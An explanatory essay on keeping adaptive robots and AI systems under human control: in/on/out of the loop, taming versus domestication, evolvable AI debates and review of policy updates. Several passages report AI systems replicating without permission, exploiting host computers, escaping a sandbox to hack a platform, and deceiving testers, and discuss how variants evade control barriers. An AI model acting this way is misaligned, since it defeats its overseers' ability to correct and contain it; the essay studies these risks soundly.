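# Human-in-the-loop control and moderated autonomy for adaptive AI and robots

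## Learning robots and the human in the loop

In human-in-the-loop control, some step of a machine's work cannot go ahead until a person acts or approves. The idea is old in engineering and fairly simple to apply to a machine whose behaviour stays the same. It is harder to apply to adaptive systems, whose behaviour keeps changing through learning or evolution after people have put them to use. Whoever is responsible for such a system has to control both its current behaviour and how it changes. One proposal is to keep the system tame, meaning that people go on shaping its behaviour and its further change and can limit or stop either (domestication extends the idea to systems that reproduce over generations). A related proposal is moderated autonomy, which has no standard definition but can be defined as permission to act or change without asking, which people grant task by task, widen when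 evidence supports it and narrow after failure.

A small delivery robot can introduce the terms. It carries meals along city pavements, steers around pedestrians and parked scooters, and learns from its own trips. Coco Robotics already runs thousands of roughly similar robots as a fleet, a set of robots under one operator. Zhou (2025), the company's chief AI scientist, writes in *Scaling Physical AI for Sidewalk Autonomy* that remote operators watch the robots and step in when one meets an ambiguous situation, and that the company is developing methods to train its models on those interventions. Jones reported in *Coco’s new delivery robot is hitting the streets* (2026) that in February 2026 Coco was launching a robot model that drives itself instead of relying on remote drivers.

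### What it means for a robot to learn

The robot works in a short cycle. Its cameras and other sensors record the street. A rule called a policy turns that record into an action, such as slowing down, steering left or stopping. The action changes the scene a little, the sensors record the result, and the cycle starts again. *Requirements for Explainability and Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in Collaborative Work* (2023) describes the same cycle for AI-based automation in general, in which the sensor data can be used to compute the next command or to train the model that computes it.

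The robot learns through training, which requires feedback. Feedback is any signal about how well an action worked, such as a meal that arrives on time, a scraped wheel, or an operator taking over the controls. An update is a change to the policy in response to feedback.

Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) formally separate acting from learning in *Position*, a paper in favour of learning after release. A policy is a function π: S → Δ(A), where S is the set of states, A is the set of actions, and Δ(A) is the set of probability distributions over those actions. Each state is the system's own compressed summary of what it has sensed and done. On a wet ramp, the delivery robot's policy might give "slow down" a probability of 0.9 and "stop" 0.1. A learning rule, σ: H → Δ(Π), uses a history of actions and observations from H to select from Π, the set of policies the system can represent. After a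 month of skids, σ might replace the old policy with one that gives "stop" a probability of 0.6 on the same ramp. People can put a check on the output of π, σ or both.

A frozen system keeps applying its policy π after σ, which searches for a better policy, has stopped. Whether a system freezes can depend on the size of its training steps. Behdin and colleagues give the example of a tiny neural network with 64 adjustable numbers, which training changes in steps. If the steps shrink to zero, the network settles permanently on one policy. If training also adjusts the step size, and it never reaches zero, the search never ends.

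Many of the field's famous systems stopped learning before release. They include AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, and the learned controllers for stratospheric balloons and for tokamaks, which are experimental fusion reactors. Behdin and colleagues call this "train-then-fix" and accept it where the problem does not change. For example, a checkers engine that has provably solved the game gains nothing from further training.

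Behdin and colleagues list four sources of change after release, and a delivery robot would meet all of them. Its own behaviour changes the street, for instance when pedestrians get used to it and stop making way. Wheels wear out and snow falls. The company or the city changes the goals, perhaps with a new speed limit. The robot also encounters things that were not in its training data. Fortune (2025) reported that a robot from Serve Robotics, another delivery company, froze in front of somebody's pet baby goat during a deployment in Los Angeles.

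It is less clear how much a system gains by learning after release. In a demonstration by Behdin and colleagues, a fixed policy fails to control a pendulum as friction builds up in its joint, while a policy that keeps learning succeeds. This is a toy problem with a clean reward. Their commercial evidence comes from Lyft and Cursor Tab. At Lyft, a ride company, a matching system that learned online brought in over $30 million a year in additional revenue. In Cursor Tab, a tool that suggests code to programmers, online learning was associated with 21% fewer suggestions and a 28% higher acceptance rate. Both sets of figures come from the companies themselves, and neither system controls a robot that could injure someone.

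Staged updating is a middle course between freezing a robot's policy and letting the robot rewrite it during operation. *Physical AI: Concepts, Techniques, and Challenges* (2026) describes it as a loop. The operator logs successes, failures, takeovers and recoveries, and engineers identify gaps, collect data to fill them, update the policy offline and validate it. Version k+1 replaces version k only after it passes a release gate. The robot still counts as adaptive because its behaviour changes in service, but the policy changes only when a new version is released.

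Behdin and colleagues accept that periodic retraining is also a learning rule. They object that people usually trigger it, which makes the timing and direction of each update depend on what people happen to know, and they would prefer the system to choose both. For control, human triggering looks more like an advantage, because it gives somebody a chance to examine the new policy before deployment.

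### In, on and out of the loop

A person's relation to a loop depends on what happens if they do nothing. If the step does not proceed until they act, they are in the loop. If it proceeds while someone watches and can intervene, that person is on the loop. If it proceeds and nobody can intervene, people are out of the loop.

*Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) gives matching definitions for control systems and suggests where each arrangement fits. Human approval before every action suits separate decisions with long gaps between them, such as planning a trajectory. Human monitoring suits work where human decisions may come too late or where not every decision needs approval. Leaving people out of the loop may be appropriate where regular communication with an operator is impossible.

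A single robot can combine these arrangements. Suppose the delivery robot halts at every road crossing until a remote operator presses a button, drives along the pavement while the operator watches the video, and retrains overnight on the day's trips without anyone checking the result. A person is then in the loop for crossings, on the loop for driving and out of the loop for learning. The company could truthfully advertise a robot with a human in the loop, even though nobody oversees the learning, which has the most lasting effects. For a similar reason, *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) extends the loop beyond immediate operation to a system's requirements, design, development, deployment and governance.

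The meaning of "human in the loop" differs between fields. In machine learning, it often just means someone whose judgements are used in training. *Society-in-the-Loop* (2017) gives the example of a user who marks an email as spam, which helps train a filter. The filter does not wait for that user before sorting the next message. Zhou uses "human-in-the-loop learning" in this looser sense for operators who correct robots that otherwise keep driving. By the stricter test, those operators are on the loop rather than in it when the robot is driving.

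A person can also be on the loop in name only. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) applied the terms to robotic weapons, and classed a weapon as fully autonomous when supervision is so limited that the person on the loop is in effect out of it. It discusses C-RAM, an American gun that shoots down incoming rockets and shells. The operator can veto the machine's decision but, according to the military analyst Peter Singer, has only half a second to do so. Even a system that waits for a person may leave little room for judgement. Israel's Iron Dome needs its operator's command to fire, but the operator has to give it almost at once.

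Engineers call the work of a person on the loop supervisory control. The idea comes from remote manipulation and from aviation, where a pilot sets the heading and altitude for an autopilot to hold and then monitors it. Around 1945, Goertz, at Argonne National Laboratory, developed mechanical arms that copied an operator's hand movements directly, so that the operator could handle radioactive material inside a sealed "hot cell". Direct control worked poorly over long distances because the operator saw the result of each movement too late. Laboratory experiments had revealed this problem by 1965, and it then occurred in space with the lunar craft Surveyor. The solution was to send the distant machine goals, constraints and plans, which it carried out using its own sensors while reporting progress and difficulties. Sheridan, who worked on this solution, compares the operator and machine to a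 human supervisor and a subordinate. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed the approach for underwater vehicles, in work that also gave rise to the familiar scales of levels of autonomy. A learning robot departs from Sheridan's model because it can change how it works between orders, which his description of the subordinate does not include.

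### Autonomy and adaptivity

Autonomy means acting without human approval, while adaptivity means changing how one acts. Automation requires neither. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist quoted by Human Rights Watch, describes an automatic robot as one that carries out a pre-programmed sequence in a structured environment, such as an arm that paints cars. In the explanatory text of the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission's *Recital 12* also separates the two properties, describing autonomy as some degree of independence from human involvement and adaptiveness as self-learning that allows a system to change while in use.

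A delivery robot with a frozen policy can be autonomous without being adaptive. It drives from the restaurant to the door without consulting anyone, but it applies the same rule to a wet ramp on its thousandth trip as on its first. Cursor Tab is adaptive but has little autonomy. The company replaces its model several times a day, but its suggestions enter a program only when the programmer accepts them.

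Limiting a robot's autonomy therefore does not limit its learning, or vice versa. For example, a city could require an operator's approval at every crossing without restricting what the robot learns. If the learned policy also governs how the robot recognises a crossing, an update could make it stop for approval less often, even though the city's rule has not changed.

### Why testing once is not enough

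Tests cover a learning robot only as it was at the time, and it keeps changing afterwards. People cannot inspect every change, so control must continue during use.

A test result applies only to the policy, robot body and conditions tested. *Physical AI: A Survey of Models, Learning, Systems, and Open Challenges* (2026), a survey of robot learning, treats earlier safety guarantees the same way, as valid only within their original assumptions. Even when a policy hasn't been changed, good trial results are an imperfect guide to how it will perform in the field. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), a dissertation, holds that reliability in the field differs fundamentally from strong performance in training or controlled evaluation. Its main evidence comes from autonomous driving, where neither a particular kind of model nor more data was enough to handle rare situations.

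Updates then make the robot's earlier test results less reliable. *SafeAdapt* (2026), a study of systems that learn from reward, reports that updates aimed at better performance often substantially degrade safety on tasks the system met earlier. If the delivery robot learns in winter to push harder when its wheels meet resistance, it may do the same in June when the resistance is someone's foot. An update may also upset the calibration of the monitor that is supposed to detect trouble, so the survey recommends testing each new policy together with its monitor, filter and fallback. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) adds that a policy which is safe after training may still cause harm while it gathers experience.

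Whether people can inspect every change depends on how many changes there are and how easy they are to read. Cursor Tab completes a round of data collection and release in one and a half to two hours, up to sixteen times a day, and handles over 400 million requests daily. Reviewers can test each version, but they cannot read the change itself because it consists of small shifts in the numbers of a neural network. Software engineers face a related difficulty with programs that reconfigure themselves while running. In *Guidelines for Artifacts to Support Industry-Relevant Research on Self-Adaptation*, Weyns, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2022) draw on a survey of 113 practitioners and conclude that people who are constantly involved in adaptation become a bottleneck, and that supervision is the preferred role. This conclusion is open to challenge because it holds only when changes come quickly.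 A company that releases one new policy a month can examine each one at length, and people can set the pace of release.

The need for continuing control also applies to robots with frozen policies in a changing street. Behdin and colleagues fairly present the argument for freezing a policy, which is that engineers can test it exhaustively, catalogue its failures and establish the bounds of its performance before release. They reply that fixed policies either degrade unsafely in a changing world or need human intervention. This is a good argument against freezing a robot's policy and leaving the robot unsupervised. It does not show that a robot which updates itself is safer than one whose frozen policy people watch and sometimes replace, but watching and replacing a policy are forms of continuing control.

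Mathematical proof might reduce the amount of inspection people have to do. *SafeAdapt* computes a region of policies that all meet the original task's safety specification, then confines updates to that region, so nobody has to check each update against the specification. The guarantee covers only what the specification covers, so a proof that a robot still stops for pedestrians would not establish how it responds to animals.

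Lyft's engineers had no such proof, and wrote that "trusting an algorithm that can update itself is difficult." Before the full release, they ran switchback experiments, alternating between policies in live service and comparing the results. Behdin and colleagues recommend that other companies keep testing as long as the policy is changing, and have a fallback policy ready in case the learner behaves unexpectedly.

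## What it means to tame an adaptive system

Taming keeps an individual system's behaviour and further change open to human correction during its working life. Domestication concerns a line of descent, with people controlling how systems are copied and selected over generations. A feral system has escaped that control. The philosopher Maarten Boudry also defines domestication by control over reproduction in Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?*, where animals are domesticated if humans decide which of them mate and feral if they escape and regain their autonomy.

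### Animals and robot fleets

Handlers catch an elephant calf in the forest and train it to haul timber. It keeps learning, and its handler corrects it every day and can chain it up when it is in a dangerous mood. The elephant is tame but not domesticated, because nobody chose its parents or chooses its mates. Its calves inherit none of the training, so handlers have to tame each one from the beginning.

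A family dog is normally both tame and domesticated. As Boudry notes, breeders select ruthlessly against aggression, and a dog that attacks a person usually dies or at least does not breed. But the result of domestication depends on what breeders want, and some who wanted aggression towards other animals got pit bulls and rottweilers. A pedigree guard dog that obeys nobody is domesticated but not tame.

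Boudry counts house cats as only partly domesticated, since most roam unsupervised. A stray that once had a home may still let people handle it, but its kittens, whose parents nobody selected, are feral and probably untamed. A reader commenting on Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* pointed out that feral animals differ from wild ones. Feral dogs descend from animals that people selected and keep some of their friendliness, whereas people never controlled the breeding of wolves. An escaped AI system would likewise start with the traits its developers gave it, and how long it kept them would depend on which traits helped it spread.

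With robots, it is less obvious what counts as a copy. Rainey (2023) writes in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* that AI devices can reproduce just by transferring algorithms from one device to another. Suppose a delivery company sends a new policy from one server to a thousand robots, making a thousand copies without building a robot. The company chose that version over others and can withdraw it, so the policy is domesticated. The robots are tame as long as operators can correct and stop them. The company has less control if software picks each new version by deliveries per hour. People still set that criterion and can halt the process, but they may not notice that the criterion favours versions that make robots crowd pedestrians.

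Now suppose the robots copy skills from each other. One robot learns to mount kerbs at speed and passes the skill to robots it meets, which keep it if their own delivery times improve. *Embodied artificial evolution* describes systems of this general kind, in which physical objects carry out reproduction, selection and fitness evaluation. The skills are still domesticated if the company can see each transfer and block or reverse it. Otherwise they are feral, even if an operator can stop every robot, so a working stop button doesn't show that anyone controls what the fleet is learning.

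### Robots that evolve

In *Robot Evolution*, Eiben, Ellers and colleagues (2021) examined how people could keep control of robots that reproduce physically. In the process they describe, each robot has a genotype, a digital specification of its body and software, and a phenotype, the physical robot. Robots that work well have a higher chance of becoming parents. A program mixes two parents' genotypes or randomly alters one parent's genotype, and a facility builds the offspring. 3D printers make the body parts, and robot arms add processors, batteries, sensors and motors from a store.

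Researchers have built partly automated facilities of this sort in Cambridge and Bristol, but most robot evolution has happened in simulation. In 2021 Eiben and colleagues thought the first robots to reproduce and evolve at least semi-autonomously would probably arrive within a decade. *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology* still describes a field in which researchers hand-design the replicator, the thing that gets copied.

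Eiben and colleagues call this way of working second-order engineering, in which people design an evolutionary system that produces the robot, rather than designing the robot themselves. For a delivery robot, engineers would choose how wheels may vary and how to score the results, and random variation would supply the designs. Engineers have less influence on the finished robot than they would if they designed it directly, partly because evolution works by producing many failures, and partly because a feature that spread for one reason can later take on a different function.

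The paper identifies a risk in each part of the process. Reproduction brings the risk of multiplication, in which a growing population uses up space, energy or raw materials. Selection brings the risk of maladaptation, because a trait that helps with the task may harm people. For example, robots that need building material might dismantle houses for the stones. The risk of domination comes from unplanned side effects of evolution. Robots that became more capable or more emotionally stable than people might end up arranging people's lives, perhaps kindly, as a parent limits where a child may go.

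Multiplication and maladaptation don't require very intelligent robots. Eiben and colleagues compare the robots to ants and wasps, whose numbers and cooperation matter more than the abilities of any one insect. Domination is more speculative because it assumes robots that surpass people in some important respect, and the paper says little about how selection would produce such robots.

Eiben and colleagues propose three controls. The most concrete is to allow reproduction only at a central facility. Its staff could count the robots, cap daily production, test offspring before release and stop evolution with a "kill switch". They could also examine a new genotype and destroy it before anyone builds the robot. This control fails if robots find another way to reproduce, which Eiben and colleagues consider very unlikely. As a further barrier, people could control the supply of an ingredient every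 robot needs. Neither measure would stop policies or skills from spreading among existing robots, because copying them doesn't require a factory.

Another control is prediction, in which simulations would forecast where evolution was heading so that people could step in early. *Real-World Robot Evolution* notes that the bodies, brains and behaviours of robots are easier to observe and control than those of natural organisms, which should help. It also notes that a robot's fitness is hard to predict because it depends on complicated interactions between its body, brain and surroundings. Eiben and colleagues admit that such forecasts are currently out of reach, but point out that weather forecasts are useful without being exact. Prediction also needs data, and robots might evolve to stop sharing theirs. The suggested remedy is a compulsory recorder like the one in an aircraft.

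The remaining control is value loading, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Engineers would build in properties that keep a robot from pursuing dangerous goals, for instance by making it unwilling to reproduce outside the central facility. But evolution changes robots' properties, possibly including these. Eiben and colleagues therefore want staff to check that each new robot still has the intended values, which they say will require new technology.

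Human affection could weaken all of these controls. People might grow fond of robots with big eyes or endearing sounds, and then give them extra energy, let them reproduce or refuse to switch them off. If people spare the robots they like, likeable features become more common, even if the robots intend none of this. Some people may also regard evolving robots as a form of life and ask whether shutting down their evolution amounts to killing. A data recorder would not prevent either reaction. Letting somebody who does not work with the robots every day decide whether to stop might help, though that person would know them less well.

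Meaningful human control requires that a system respond to relevant human reasons and that its conduct trace back to a person who understands it. Even if the controls work, they leave the second condition unmet, because, as Eiben and colleagues acknowledge, nobody yet understands robot evolution well enough to be that person.

### Breeders and ecosystems

*Evolvable AI*, a paper by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry published in PNAS in April 2026, raises a similar question about AI systems in general. It considers systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can evolve. It distinguishes breeder scenarios, in which humans set the fitness criteria and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment and control erodes. This closely matches the distinction between domesticated and feral.

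The two scenarios also run differently as computer programs. *Evolutionary Self-Replication as a Mechanism for Producing Artificial Intelligence* (2021) explains that an ordinary evolutionary algorithm has a central process that selects and copies individuals at set times. In a self-replicating system, organisms meet the conditions for survival or disappear, and those that last longer tend to make more copies. Tierra, an experiment with such organisms, let small programs compete for memory and processing time inside a closed environment. Parasites appeared, then parasites of parasites, though nobody had selected for either.

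Müller and colleagues want to keep AI in the breeder scenario. In a statement titled *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, says that reproduction must stay under central human control that is "absolute and complete". Boudry thinks the danger is less close but still supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents. They disagree about whether people will keep control of breeding and how much control is enough.

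### Whether selection produces selfish machines

The dispute began when Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, published *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Earlier accounts of dangerous AI often relied on some flaw in training. Hendrycks argued that competition would produce selfish systems without one. His starting point was the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection:

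1. Individuals vary.
2. Variants differ in how well they survive and reproduce.
3. Offspring inherit those differences.

AI development meets these conditions. Companies make many systems, some succeed, and developers copy the features of the successful ones.

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI development satisfies this minimal definition but deny that selfishness follows. They draw on the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea that evolution can be more or less Darwinian. In the clearest cases, offspring inherit small random changes from a few parents. Engineers, by contrast, foresee some effects of their changes, redesign whole systems at once, borrow from competitors and can select for obedience. The more that planning directs the process, the less reason there is to expect the traits that undirected selection tends to produce.

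The point about borrowing between lineages is a weak part of this argument. Boudry and Friederich say that borrowing mixes lines of descent so much that natural selection becomes ineffective. *The evolution of AI*, a commentary by Rob Brooks in Open Forum, points out that bacteria acquire antibiotic resistance by copying genes from quite different bacteria, without having to wait for the right mutation. Both points can be true, because borrowing makes a family tree a poor guide to a system's traits but also lets a useful trait spread faster. In a fleet whose robots share skills, a dangerous habit could spread to robots with no common history.

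The example of dogs supports their broader point well: the result depends on who selects and for what. Müller and colleagues agree, but the two sides disagree about where current AI development falls. Müller and colleagues say some techniques are gradually moving towards an ecosystem. Their example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which picks a coding agent from an archive, has a language model write a new version, and tests that version on benchmarks. The agents' ability to improve their own code can also improve. Boudry replies that human designers chose the benchmarks, which largely determine which agents have offspring. If control over copying is the test, he is right that this is breeding.

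### Whether breeders can keep control

Müller and colleagues have a better argument about the traits that people select for. Breeding a cow to give more milk doesn't make it harder to fence in, but AI developers select for cognitive capacity, which may help a system evade the people controlling it. Boudry answers that chess programs have become far stronger than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control, so a drive to escape does not automatically come with intelligence. The example supports that narrow claim, but a chess program can only choose moves. An agent that writes software and uses other computers has abilities that would also help it get around a restriction, whether or not it has any drive to do so.

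AI systems may also have many breeders. Boudry quotes Müller and colleagues, who observe that anyone can copy and modify openly available models. A company may select for docility, while platforms that use its model may select for engagement and attackers may select for offensive ability. Boudry compares this to traditional dog breeding, in which thousands of people pursued different aims without a central plan. He says that if criminals breed an AI system that causes harm, the harm comes from human intentions, not from blind evolution.

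This reply settles what to call the process but gives little reassurance to anyone except the breeder. A system can be domesticated from its breeder's point of view and still be uncontrollable for everybody else it affects. If a thief selects delivery robots for their skill at slipping past locked gates, the robots are under human control, but the people responsible for the gates can't control them.

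Boudry condensed his case into a letter to PNAS, which appeared in July with Müller, Steels and Szathmáry's *Reply to Boudry* (2026). The reply stresses that breeders of complex AI will have to judge systems by their visible behaviour (their phenotype), and that such tests can miss rare catastrophic failures. In a further response, *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry agrees that this carries some risk but notes that dog breeders worked the same way for millennia without knowing anything about genes.

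The comparison with dogs is limited because a company can copy one policy to a large fleet, whereas a breeder who misjudges one dog has made a mistake about only that dog. Suppose a policy fails dangerously once in 100,000 runs. A company that tests it 10,000 times has about a 90% chance of seeing no failure. If its fleet then carries out a million runs a day, it will have about ten dangerous failures a day.

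The parties also disagree about deception. Müller and colleagues say that deception, whether it evolves or emerges from training, gives AI systems leverage over people. Boudry argues that deception requires something that stands to gain from it. A moth with misleading wing patterns meets this condition, even without conscious intention, because the patterns help its genes spread. A language model's survival does not depend on fooling users, so he thinks it only reproduces the appearance of deception from human texts. He adds that laboratories select against this behavior by retraining models that show it.

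For control, whether people draw the wrong conclusion from a test matters more than whether the deception is genuine. Boudry himself accepts that the appearance of deception can be worrying enough. Retraining also removes only the misleading behaviour that laboratories detect, so if detection is poor, the remaining models may include those whose misleading behaviour is hardest to find.

Müller and colleagues discuss how close the danger is, citing experiments in which AI systems replicated themselves without explicit prompting or made unauthorised copies by exploiting weaknesses in the host computers. They say that these abilities did not evolve, but make a move to the ecosystem scenario possible. A reader of Boudry's response raised another case, in which agents running on OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.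 These agents were untamed because they acted beyond the limits people had set. The reader's account does not show a feral lineage, which would require altered copies to pass on whatever helped them spread, but a system can do serious damage long before it meets that condition.

### How complete control has to be

The demand for complete control rests on the claim that any imperfect barrier to reproduction favours the variants best at getting past it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Boudry accepts this claim and concludes that feral AI would be very hard to eradicate.

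Suppose each copy of a system tries to reproduce without permission n times, and the control blocks a share c of those attempts. Each copy then leaves an average of R = n(1 − c) successors. If the control blocks 99% of attempts by an ordinary variant and 98% of attempts by a slightly more evasive one, each evasive copy leaves twice as many successors. After ten generations, the ratio of evasive to ordinary copies has grown about a thousandfold.

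But a line of descent grows only if R is above 1. With ten attempts per copy, the ordinary variant leaves an average of 0.1 successors and the evasive one 0.2, so both die out unless a much more evasive variant appears first. With a hundred attempts, the ordinary variant holds steady and the evasive one doubles every generation. Imperfect control may therefore be enough for physical robots, which need time and parts to reproduce. Software that copies itself easily leaves much less room for error, so the demand for near-perfect control is more reasonable there.

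If control did fail, Boudry expects an arms race without a final winner. He points out that defenders have contained computer viruses for decades and that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. In his paper with Friederich, however, he writes that most computer viruses lack any source of variation and are therefore only a marginal case of natural selection. The success in containing them is thus weak evidence about how well defenders could contain programs that evolve.

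Müller and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Boudry objects that precaution can also do harm, and cites deaths from air pollution that nuclear power could have prevented. His objection is sound against a general ban on useful technology, but weaker against the measure they all support, because a company can offer most of the benefits of AI without releasing agents that copy themselves.

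Regulators would still need to recognise such agents. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, suggest asking "Can this system become a lineage?" They would look for five properties:

- The system can create new instances of itself.
- Changes to its prompts, memories, code or policies persist in later versions.
- It has some means of producing variation, such as rewriting its own code.
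- Rewards, markets or some other pressure favour certain variants.
- It can act on its environment, for example through cloud services or robots.

A fleet of delivery robots that copy skills from each other has all five, at least for the skills. A fleet that takes its updates from one server cannot create new instances by itself, provided that someone at the company approves each release. Rana and Singh also want developers to keep records of descent and use signed, revocable variants. They call for measurable thresholds, but they list prohibitions, such as no unsupervised self-deployment, and required safeguards, such as sandboxed execution and shutdown tests. They do not say how much variation or selection is too much.

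### What taming can promise

Control over copying does not ensure that an individual system behaves well. In *Bounded Alignment*, Minai (2025) argues that nobody could ensure this, even in principle, for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad competence like that of animals and humans. People can expect at most bounded alignment, in which the agent's behaviour is almost always acceptable, though not necessarily optimal, for almost everyone it deals with or affects. Minai would hold such agents to the standard of well-behaved humans and trained animals.

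The argument starts from the premise that the agent is a complex adaptive system in a complex environment. The agent's behaviour emerges from its interaction with that environment, so designers cannot foresee every situation or what the agent will do in it. Its values emerge in the same way and can change with experience. An agent whose body and senses differ from those of people may also lack a shared framework for agreeing with them about values.

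Minai also describes a trade-off between safety and usefulness. Safety attributes include obedience, honesty and transparency, while performance attributes include autonomy, creativity and lifelong learning. A robot that keeps meeting new situations needs the performance attributes, but they also enable it to deceive or disobey. Continued learning could gradually erase any "factory settings" for good behaviour.

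Minai overstates part of this argument when he claims that even a robot waiter would need all thirteen of the performance attributes he lists, including abilities that humans lack. Delivery robots already do useful work with far less, partly because remote operators help when a robot is stuck. The trade-off is real, but people can ease it by narrowing the robot's job or staying available to help.

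Engineers can guarantee some limits on an adaptive system even when they cannot predict its behaviour. For example, a mechanical governor can hold a delivery robot to walking pace whatever its policy has learned, as long as the robot cannot alter the governor. This does not guarantee good conduct, since a slow robot can still block a wheelchair ramp.

Bounded alignment is also a weak standard for a fleet. If a thousand robots each meet 200 people a day and 99.9% of those encounters are acceptable, the fleet still has 200 unacceptable encounters a day. The definition does not distinguish between a robot that rings its bell too often and one that knocks somebody into the road. Anyone using it would have to specify how often each kind of failure may occur, and to whom, because "almost all humans" could leave out the same few people every time.

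Taming cannot ensure good behaviour in every case, but it can ensure that certain outer limits hold, that people notice unacceptable behaviour within them, and that they can then correct the system, restrict it or take it out of service. This is a more definite standard than Minai's. It may be enough when harm is slow or reversible, as when a robot habitually blocks ramps. Correction comes too late for sudden and permanent harm, so people have to rely on the outer limits or keep the system out of the situation altogether.

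Nobody can guarantee the temper of a working elephant, so its handlers chain it and keep it away from crowds. The chain works partly because the elephant cannot redesign it. A learning robot's updates could change how it responds to a stop command, so people have to build the robot in a way that prevents this.

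## Where a human can intervene in a learning system

People can intervene in a learning robot's actions, in its learning, or in the release of a changed policy, and a single case can involve all three.

Several times in one week, a remote operator has to stop a delivery robot because it fails to give way to someone with a white cane on the red brick pavement outside an eye clinic. On Sunday night the company trains a new policy on the week's trips, and on Monday morning the whole fleet starts using it. The new policy slows down on red brick but has learned nothing about canes.

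### The action

An operator can approve an action before the robot takes it, correct it while it is under way, or stop the robot. She sees video from the robot's cameras, perhaps with a line showing its planned path.

The time the operator has to intervene depends on whether the robot waits for her. At a kerb it can wait as long as she needs, but her approval can become outdated. She may approve a crossing because she sees a gap in the traffic, and a van may turn into the street four seconds later. On the pavement the robot keeps moving, so she has much less time. A robot moving at 1.5 metres per second reaches a person three metres ahead in two seconds. If transmitting the video and her command takes half a second in total, she has at most a second and a half to notice the problem and press the button, and the time needed for braking reduces that further.

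A person supervising a driving system fails to stop errors that she cannot see, sees too late or mistakes for normal driving. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* describes similar difficulties for operators whom armed forces keep "in the kill chain" of an automated weapon. These operators know only what the system provides, have little time, and may be biased by how it presents information. They can also come to trust the machine too much.

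Even a perfect operator would leave the learning unsupervised, because she judges the policy only in the situations she watches. Two policies can behave identically in those situations and differently elsewhere. On Monday the robot slows for every cane user outside the clinic, so she has no reason to step in, but she can't tell from this how it would behave on grey paving. Gradual changes are also hard to catch one action at a time. A robot that passes pedestrians at 60 centimetres in January, 50 in February and 40 in March may never do anything on a particular day that makes an operator intervene.

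### The learning

People can shape what a robot learns in several ways. An operator can demonstrate a behaviour, such as steering the robot around a man with a cane, and training then adjusts the policy to act more as she did. She can also correct the robot by taking over or marking an action as wrong. An engineer can write a reward, a rule that scores outcomes so that training favours actions that lead to higher scores. Somebody also has to choose which of the robot's trips to use as training data.

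Human help is most valuable where data are scarce. Methnani, Aler Tubella and colleagues (2021) note in *Let Me Take Over* that people can supply expert knowledge about rare events that an algorithm could not acquire on its own. Cane users may appear in very few of a robot's trips, so the robot could learn more from a handful of good demonstrations than from another month of ordinary driving.

The people doing this work see examples and summaries, but not the general rule that training will extract from them. They have until the next training run to respond, which is far longer than a second and a half, but they also have far more to review. If a thousand robots each make 20 trips a day, spending one minute on every trip would take about 333 hours of work a day. In practice, people review a sample, or the trips that software has flagged.

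A robot that learns from demonstrations picks up the demonstrator's bad habits along with the good ones. If engineers discard trips that ended in a human takeover because the robot did not complete them, they remove the cases in which it needed help. If they treat every trip without a correction as a good one, the robot learns to repeat the mistakes the operator missed.

Rewards can go wrong even when every number in them looks sensible. Suppose the robot loses one point for each minute a meal is late and 50 points for each collision. On a late trip, pushing through a crowd saves two minutes. If pushing causes a collision with probability *p*, it gains 2 − 50*p* points on average, which is positive whenever *p* is below 4%. Training would therefore favour pushing even if the robot hit somebody on one crowded trip in fifty. The engineer may have chosen 50 points to mark collisions as very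 bad, but in effect she made one collision equivalent to 50 minutes of lateness.

Corrections can be hard to interpret because the same correction can change both a system's current action and its later policy. *Toward a Unified Framework for Collaborative Design of Human-AI Interaction* (Bhatt and Mayer, 2026) describes a warehouse robot that combines an operator's speech with the direction of her gaze. The robot proposes to stop at 1.5 metres, she says "1m instead", and it replans. The system also logs her override as a preference, so her correction teaches the robot too. But she may have wanted one metre only because a pallet was in the way. A separate "this time only" control would let her change the current action without recording a preference.

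Bhatt and Mayer have not built or tested their design. They acknowledge not knowing how the learning would cope with contradictory corrections, or whether explanations would help or hinder someone working under time pressure. In *Responsible Personalisation*, Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues (2026) raise similar concerns about robots that adapt to people. Human feedback can be inconsistent and change over time, and waiting for it slows the robot down and makes the system harder to scale. They also distinguish adaptation, which the robot initiates, from customisation, where the user sets a parameter directly. A direct setting is cruder but easier to supervise, because a user who sets a minimum passing distance of one metre knows what she has changed and doesn't have to guess at the combined effect of a hundred corrections.

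In the clinic case, every correction was right, but canes and red brick appeared together each time, so the corrections fitted two different lessons and the system learned the wrong one. The operator, who saw only her own screen, could hardly have known that all the corrections came from one street. An engineer who checked their source could have noticed this and added encounters from other streets.

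### The release

A human reviewer can intervene at release by deciding whether a changed policy may go into use. The reviewer sees test scores for the old and new policies, recordings of failures and perhaps a list of situations in which the two behave differently. Staff who inspect the offspring of evolving robots at a central facility make the same kind of decision about the offspring's bodies.

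She can take days or weeks if the company lets her, but in the meantime the robots on the street keep running the old policy and failing outside the clinic. A mistake is also more serious here than at the operator's desk, since one approval can change every robot in the fleet.

Tests miss the errors they do not provoke. If engineers test the new policy by replaying the encounters outside the clinic, it will pass every time. Repeated attempts also make it more likely that an unacceptable policy will pass. Suppose a test passes an unacceptable policy 5% of the time, and engineers keep adjusting a rejected policy and resubmitting it. If they submit up to 20 versions, all unacceptable, and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. To keep that chance below 5%, the test would have to pass only 0.25% of unacceptable policies at each attempt. A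 reviewer who sees only the successful version needs to know how many failed before it.

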